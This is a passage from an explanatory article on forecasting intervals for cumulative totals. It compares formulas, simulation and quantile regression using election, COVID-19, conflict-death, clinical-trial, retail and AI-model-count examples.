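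Cherian and colleagues assume that if they could fit the rule to every county in the country, the remaining errors would be independent. The outstanding counties are still correlated in the simulation, because they all depend on the same rule, and its coefficients, estimated from the early counties, may be wrong. Refitting the rule in step 4 captures that shared error, which doesn't cancel in the state total.

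The Post had moved to quantile regression to avoid using a covariance matrix, but it returned to simulation because it needed state totals. The conformal correction is still useful in the new model because it supplies error distributions that need not be normal, but it can't supply the dependence between counties. If late-counting counties all differ from early ones in a way that race, education and past votes don't capture, the independence assumption fails and the interval for the state will be too narrow.

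It is hard to say whether the interval was too narrow in 2024, because Cherian and colleagues report no coverage for either the 2020 or the 2024 model. They aim for about 90% coverage and show smaller forecast errors for Florida's 2020 count. The coverage rates from Virginia in 2019 are for the abandoned covariance method. Bronner and colleagues said at the time that news organisations don't usually publish how their live forecasts performed, which makes comparison difficult.

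### A bootstrap that was too sure of Wisconsin

A study of polls from the same election shows that a simulation can also leave out the most important error. In *Post-2024 U.S. Presidential Election Analysis of Election and Poll Data*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) used the 2016 and 2020 elections to estimate the polling error for each party in each state, then corrected the polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign. They used small area estimation, a set of methods that borrow information from other places when one place has little data. The corrected polls gave the right winner in all 44 states with usable polls, while simple poll averages were wrong in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin.

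Zheng and colleagues estimated the probability of naming the wrong winner in each state, first with a standard bootstrap and then with a conformal method. The table gives the ratio of Democratic to Republican votes for five of the states.

| State | Predicted ratio | Actual ratio | Bootstrap standard error | Chance of wrong winner: bootstrap | Conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 0.885 | 0.983 | 1.1% | below 0.01% | 34% |
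| Michigan | 0.936 | 0.971 | 1.0% | below 0.01% | 49% |
| Pennsylvania | 0.927 | 0.966 | 1.0% | below 0.01% | 49% |
| Nevada | 0.978 | 0.939 | 1.3% | 3.8% | 49% |
| Florida | 0.795 | 0.766 | 1.0% | below 0.01% | 4.7% |

The bootstrap's standard errors were far too small. Wisconsin's actual ratio was 11%, or more than nine standard errors, above the prediction. The 90% intervals computed from these standard errors would have missed the result in all 11 states that Zheng and colleagues list.

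They suspect that the usual resampling is insensitive to the real uncertainty. The bootstrap probably produced a confidence interval rather than a prediction interval, because it measured how much the prediction would vary if they refitted the model but left out how far the polls in a new election might stray from their past bias.

For the conformal estimates, they fitted the model to 2020 and used 2016 as the held-out election. They justify this by the similarities between 2016 and 2024: Donald Trump was the Republican candidate, a Democrat was in the White House, and the polls made observers too confident of a Democratic win. Nobody could have known the last similarity before the 2024 votes came in. To get enough held-out cases, they also counted each poll separately and grouped states by political leaning, but polls of the same state in the same election share much of their error.

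The conformal figures are more believable than the bootstrap's, but not very informative. They give six states the same 49.4% chance of a wrong winner, although the predicted ratios range from 0.909 to 0.978. This may be because the predicted margin cancels out in the formula as printed. The correct calls in all six states do not prove that 49.4% is too high. The probability of six correct calls would have been below 2% if the errors were independent, but about one half if one national polling error decided all six.

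## Choosing a method on the evidence

In many of the tests described so far, researchers evaluated their own methods. Public forecasting hubs offer a broader comparison, because many teams predict the same counts on the same dates and the organisers score the predictions. But a team may rank highly because it has better data or more skill, so we can't tell from the rankings alone which methods are best.

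### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

A laboratory at the University of Massachusetts and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. Each week, teams submitted quantiles for deaths in every state over the next four weeks. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks. It scored forecasts of each week's deaths. Beyond the first week, these are easier to forecast than a running total.

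Only three models had 95% intervals with coverage within 5 percentage points of the target. (The article's text gives the number as two, but its own table also shows 91% for DeepGLEAM.) Three others covered less than half of the outcomes. The table shows seven of the 28 models, with each weighted interval score divided by the baseline's. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals | Relative score |
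|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 90% | 53% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 56% | 0.63 |
| DeepGLEAM | 91% | 70% | 0.83 |
| Baseline | 88% | 51% | 1.00 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 87% | 46% | 3.17 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 52% | 22% | 0.75 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 31% | 9% | 1.37 |

The baseline simply took last week's deaths as its median and set the spread from past week-to-week changes, yet its 95% intervals had better coverage than 24 of the other 27 models. Eighteen models still scored better than the baseline because their central forecasts were closer to the outcomes. In an extreme example, the USC model scored 25% better even though its intervals missed almost half the outcomes. A hospital that needed a reliable upper limit would have made a poor choice if it had picked that model for its score.

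The results are not enough to determine which family of methods is best. The top models included some that represented how infection spreads and others that mostly extrapolated trends. The models also used different data, and some teams changed theirs over time. Cramer and colleagues point out that the hub never collected experiments in which a team added or removed one feature, so explaining the ranking by the models' features would be confounded.

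### Combining forecasts

The hub's ensemble combined the teams' forecasts one quantile at a time, at first averaging them and later taking their median. It was seldom the best forecast for a particular state and week, but it was the most consistent model, ranking in the top half for more than 75% of its forecasts.

Taylor and Taylor (2023), in *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality in the United States*, compared ways of combining the hub's forecasts of cumulative deaths. They used 52 series (the 50 states, the District of Columbia and the whole country) and forecasts up to four weeks ahead. The table gives the average interval score, in deaths, of the 95% intervals over 30 weeks. All the rules in the table combined the same forecasts, so differences in score come from the rules.

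| Rule for each limit | Interval score |
|---|---|
| Average weighted by past accuracy at that quantile | 1,070 |
| Average weighted by past interval score | 1,087 |
| Simple average | 1,199 |
| Median | 1,505 |
| Limit from the team with the best past score | 1,761 |
| Lowest lower limit and highest upper limit | 3,986 |

Choosing the team with the best record was 47% worse than averaging all the teams' forecasts. Weighting teams by past accuracy helped, but most of the gain came from the series with many deaths. The typical series improved by about 4%, and the 18 states with the fewest deaths did slightly worse. A forecaster without a long record of scores therefore loses little by using a simple average.

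The median did worse than the average here, although it had been very useful in the first weeks of the pandemic, when some forecasts were extreme. One likely reason is that most teams' intervals were too narrow, and the few wide ones widen the average interval but have little effect on the median.

Two forecasts can be combined by averaging their interval limits or by averaging their probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives the 20-site trial a 90% interval of 343 to 457 patients and another gives 283 to 397. Averaging the limits gives 313 to 427, which is no wider than either original and does not reflect the disagreement. Averaging the probabilities means drawing half of the simulated outcomes from each forecast. If both distributions are normal, the 90% interval is then 295 to 445. This method is safer if the forecasters disagree because nobody knows which assumption is right, but it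 counts that uncertainty twice if each forecast already allows for it.

Combining forecasts does not remove an error that they all share. When deaths rose quickly in North Dakota in late 2020 and in Florida in 2021, the hub ensemble's 95% intervals covered less than 80% of the outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they covered at least 95%, but only because they were very wide. The models also shared a slow response to turning points, as seen in forecasts of COVID-19 cases.

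### Deaths in armed conflict

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs a similar contest on war deaths. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes 24 entries from 13 teams, which forecast monthly deaths by country, by grid cell about 55 km across, or both. Teams first forecast each year from 2018 to 2023 using only data from before that year, then submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before the outcomes existed.

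Deaths from state-based conflicts are harder to forecast than COVID-19 deaths because 87% of country-months have none and a few have thousands. The main measure is the continuous ranked probability score, which equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantiles. Randahl and Vegelius (2024), in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models*, report the country scores for 2018 to 2023. Lower values are better in both columns.

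| Forecast | Ranked probability score | Score of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| What followed similar sequences in the past | 44.9 | 807 |
| Simulated conflict states with a quantile forest | 45.9 | 868 |
| Random forest using newspaper topics | 47.5 | 770 |
| Neural network for quantiles | 47.9 | 836 |
| The country's past 12 months (benchmark) | 49.4 | 874 |
| Quantiles of the country's own history | 54.5 | 943 |
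| Negative binomial fitted to the country's own history | 56.1 | 899 |
| Always zero (benchmark) | 56.8 | 1,137 |
| Poisson regression | 111.6 | 2,211 |
| Negative binomial regression | 132.1 | 2,277 |
| Poisson around the last count (benchmark) | 158.2 | 3,137 |

The top four entries used quite different methods, but they also used different data. One drew on more than six million newspaper articles. The runner-up, by Randahl and Vegelius, is a hybrid that simulates each country's path month by month through four states: peace, escalation, war and de-escalation. Random forests estimate the chance of moving to another state, and a quantile regression forest gives the number of deaths whenever there is fighting. Adding up the monthly deaths in each simulated path would also give an interval for a cumulative total, though the challenge scored only single months.

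A few comparisons within the challenge come closer to isolating the effect of the method. Two teams at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology used only each country's own record of deaths. One took quantiles of the past counts, and the other fitted a negative binomial distribution to them. The quantiles had the better ranked probability score and the negative binomial the better interval score, so neither clearly won. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the quantile entry chose a separate length of history for each horizon.

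The shape of the trend affected scores far more than the choice of count distribution when Patrick Brandt of the University of Texas at Dallas entered different versions of the same kind of regression. Replacing the Poisson with a negative binomial made the ranked probability score 18% worse. Using flexible curves for the trends raised the scores into the millions with every distribution, probably because the curves rose steeply beyond the range of the data.

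At the grid level, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, built a program that chose among methods. It first estimated the probability of any deaths in a cell, then the distribution of the number of deaths if there were any. For the second step it tried quantile regression forests, another kind of forest, and boosted trees that fit a log-normal distribution, all on the same data. The program chose the log-normal version for 75% of the models covering the whole region. This is a fair test of the methods, and it favours assuming a distribution when non-zero outcomes are scarce. The result applies only to the cells where deaths occurred, less than 0.4% of the total in an average month.

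Rankings also changed between periods. PRIO reported in February 2025, partway through the live forecasts, that the benchmark based on the past 12 months was leading at both levels. At country level, the simulated conflict states and Brandt's negative binomial regression followed closely, although the regression had ranked 15th of 20 for 2018 to 2023. Over the full live period, Mittermaier and colleagues ranked first among the teams at grid level. Their advantage is hard to see in the averages because almost all cells have no deaths. From 2018 to 2023, their main model improved on a forecast of zero everywhere by 1% to 12%, depending on the year.

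### Predicting enrolment from other trials

Clinical trials provide a larger set of separate outcomes. *Deep Learning-based Prediction of Clinical Trial Enrollment with Uncertainty Estimates* used more than 11,000 trials to train and test a neural network that takes a trial's plan as input and outputs the two parameters of a gamma distribution for the number of patients. The method combines regression with a formula and can be used before any site has opened.

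The study's nominal 90% intervals covered 78.7% of the outcomes in 1,000 test trials. If the trials were independent, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, too small for chance to explain the 11.3-point shortfall. The intervals were also wide, with a median width of 99 patients, while the median trial in the data enrolled 85. A conformal correction would be the obvious remedy, and the study could have reserved some of the 1,000 other trials it used for model selection to calculate one.

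The same study also simulated the duration of 174 trials from the same Poisson-gamma model with parameters from two sources, the network and a direct fit to similar past trials. The network's average error was 7.5 months, compared with 10.6 for the direct fit. The actual duration fell within three months of the forecast for 32% of the trials with the network and 15% with the direct fit. These figures measure accuracy, not calibration, but they suggest that good starting parameters matter a lot when a trial has no record of its own.

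No published study appears to have tested a formula, a simulation and a quantile regression on the same cumulative total with the same data. The insurance back-tests isolate the effect of the method because they ran several models on the same triangles, but they did not include quantile regression. In the M5 retail competition and the hubs, the effect of the method can't be separated from the skill of the teams. A forecaster therefore has to choose mainly by which method's requirements the situation meets.

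### Matching the method to the problem

Having too few comparable past outcomes rules out more methods than anything else. A comparable outcome is a total over the same length of time, for a similar kind of case, with random variation independent of the other outcomes, so overlapping weekly forecasts or sites in the same trial do not count separately. With fewer than nine comparable outcomes, even the simplest conformal correction cannot give a finite 90% interval. With about 50 cases for each predictor, each fitted limit undercovers by less than one percentage point, according to the formula from Bai and colleagues.

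A moderate number of past totals, such as 50, is more useful for setting the width of an interval than for fitting its limits. If forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, 50 of them give a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation of about 0.84 to 1.25 times the estimate. But 50 cases are too few for a quantile regression with five predictors.

A plug-in interval is unsuitable unless the forecast horizon is much shorter than the record used to estimate the rate. A long horizon also gives conditions more time to change, and formulas that assume a steady rate don't allow for this. Two teams in the COVID-19 hub forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their scores at that horizon were 2.9 to 4 times as bad as at one week. Most of the deterioration came from deaths that exceeded the forecasts.

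Simulation has a clear advantage when users need totals by region, by month and overall, because one set of simulated outcomes gives all the totals and they agree with one another. Quantile regression needs a separate fit for each, and the results may be inconsistent.

Estimating the far tail requires either many past outcomes or a strong assumption about its shape. With 99 comparable past totals, the highest is, on average, a 99% limit. With fewer, the tail has to come from a formula or simulation, and there are too few past totals to confirm that its shape is right.

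When conditions change, methods that learn quickly work better, but only if outcomes also arrive quickly. An adaptive correction suits weekly sales but is nearly useless for a forecast that takes three years to resolve. For a forecast that slow, the forecaster has to use judgment to include possible changes in a simulation. How often the forecast is rerun matters least in choosing a method. In the enrolment study, the trained network took 0.07 seconds and the direct fit took 8.7 seconds, and few forecasters would notice the difference.

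The table sets out the three families and the main hybrids. The numbers of outcomes are rough guides.

| Method | Comparable past outcomes | Long horizon, short record | Several groupings | Far tail | Changing conditions | Frequent reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected formula | None needed | Good if the rate is steady | Needs correlations | Depends on the assumed distribution | Only drift of known shape | Fastest |
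| Monte Carlo simulation | None needed, but helpful for checking | Good if each run draws new parameters | Best | Depends on assumptions; needs many runs | Can include scenarios | Usually fast enough |
| Quantile regression | About 50 per predictor | Needs past cases with the same horizon | One fit per total | Poor beyond the data | Slow to learn | Fast once fitted |
| Quantile regression with conformal correction | As above, plus at least 9 held out, preferably 100 | As above | One fit per total | A 99% interval needs 99 held out | Good with quick feedback | Fast once fitted |
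| Formula or simulation, with a shared factor estimated from past totals | About 10 to 50 | Good if past totals had the same horizon | Good | Depends on the factor's distribution | Covers shocks like past ones | Fast |
| Simulation that resamples errors from whole past periods | About 100 periods | Poor | Good | Poor beyond the data | Slow to learn | Fast |
| Formula with parameters learned from other cases | Thousands of other cases | Works with no record | Good if simulated | Needs a correction | Slow to learn | Fast once fitted |

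A forecaster who can run two methods from different rows of the table can average their forecasts. A large difference between the forecasts is a reason to look for the assumption that causes it.

### A manager with one trial

The manager of the 20-site trial has 200 patients after 100 days and wants a 90% interval for the next 200 days. With no finished trials to fit a quantile regression to, the manager can use the corrected formula or a simulation. If all the sites are open and recruiting steadily, the formula gives 400 ± 57, and a simulation would only check the arithmetic. If ten more sites are waiting for approval, the manager should simulate their opening dates.

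The harder decision is how much to allow for influences that all the sites share. With no past trials, the manager has to judge this. An allowance of 10% widens the interval to ±87, and the manager should report the 10% as an assumption so that others can replace it. After another 100 days at the same pace, the same allowance would give an interval of about ±44 for the final total. The manager also needs to test for a slowdown at each update.

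If the company can supply 50 finished trials of similar size, the manager should still keep the formula but replace the judgment with an estimate from those trials' forecast errors. If that estimate also came to ± 87, its uncertainty would mean the right half-width could be anywhere from about 73 to 108, which is imprecise but better than a guess. The formula would still supply the part that depends on this trial's own record, such as how long its sites have been open.

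### A retailer with thousands of series

Quantile regression is the natural choice for a shop chain that has three years of weekly sales for 5,000 products and wants to know how much of each to order for the next four weeks. The chain can make the four-week total the target, fit boosted trees with the pinball loss, and correct the limits using the most recent periods, held out from fitting. New outcomes arrive every week, so an adaptive correction can follow changes in demand. Products that sell only a few units need separate checks, because an average over all products can hide poor coverage among them.

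The data set contains less independent information than its size suggests. Three years contain only 39 four-week periods that do not overlap, and one hot summer or price rise affects thousands of products at once. If the misses of 5,000 products have a correlation of just 0.05, the retailer learns about as much about coverage from one period as it would from 20 independent products. Over 39 periods, that is still plenty for fitting the limits of single products.

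The chain's total sales have only 39 past outcomes. If all periods were alike, the next total would have a 97.5% chance of not exceeding the highest of these, but only three of the past periods are comparable to December. The retailer should therefore forecast the total separately, using a simple model with a few predictors, or simulate it by resampling the products' errors from whole past periods. Simulation also gives consistent totals by region and category, which helps if different managers order from the same warehouse.

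### Counting future AI models

Some laws apply to AI models based on how much computation was used to train them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so regulators want to know how many models will exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a 90% interval of 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028.

An analyst repeating this work has almost nothing to calibrate on. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is usually considered the first model above the threshold, so there will be only four yearly counts by the end of 2026. These counts are also uncertain, because many developers do not publish how much computation they used for training and outsiders have to estimate it. A model near the threshold can move across it when the estimate changes. The analyst should therefore keep dated versions of the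 counts, as with revised disease data.

Four outcomes are too few for quantile regression, and a Poisson formula would leave out most of the uncertainty. Suppose 50 models are above the threshold today and the total grows by 60% a year, reaching 205 after three years. The Poisson formula would account only for chance in the arrival of the 155 new models, giving a 90% interval of about ± 20. But if the growth rate were 40%, the total would be 137, and at 80% it would be 292. The growth rate is a shared factor, since faster growth in spending or chip supply raises the count for every developer at once, and its effect compounds each year.

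The remaining method is simulation. Each run would draw a growth rate for total training computation, a way of dividing it among models and a number of developers, and then count the models above the threshold. The analyst should draw these inputs jointly, because a shortage of chips might both slow growth and concentrate computation in fewer companies. Some of the inputs have longer records than the count, so the analyst can check the assumed spread of growth rates against past years. The analyst can also test the simulation on lower thresholds, which have longer histories, for instance by starting it in 2020 and forecasting how many models would pass 10²³ operations. But counts at different thresholds all depend on the same growth in computation, so success at three thresholds is only slightly stronger evidence than success at one.

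Changing what is counted may help more than refining the forecasting model. Kumar and Manning also counted AI models whose training computation was within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. Their median forecast for this count stayed at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, because the threshold rises as models use more computation. A regulator who can choose between a fixed and a relative threshold would find the relative one easier to plan for, but it would not suit a law meant to cover every model above a fixed level of capability.

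If the law fixes the absolute threshold, the analyst should publish the interval with the assumptions behind each end and update it when each year's count arrives. The 90% level is the analyst's judgment. At one outcome a year, collecting the nine cases needed for even the simplest correction would take until the 2030s.
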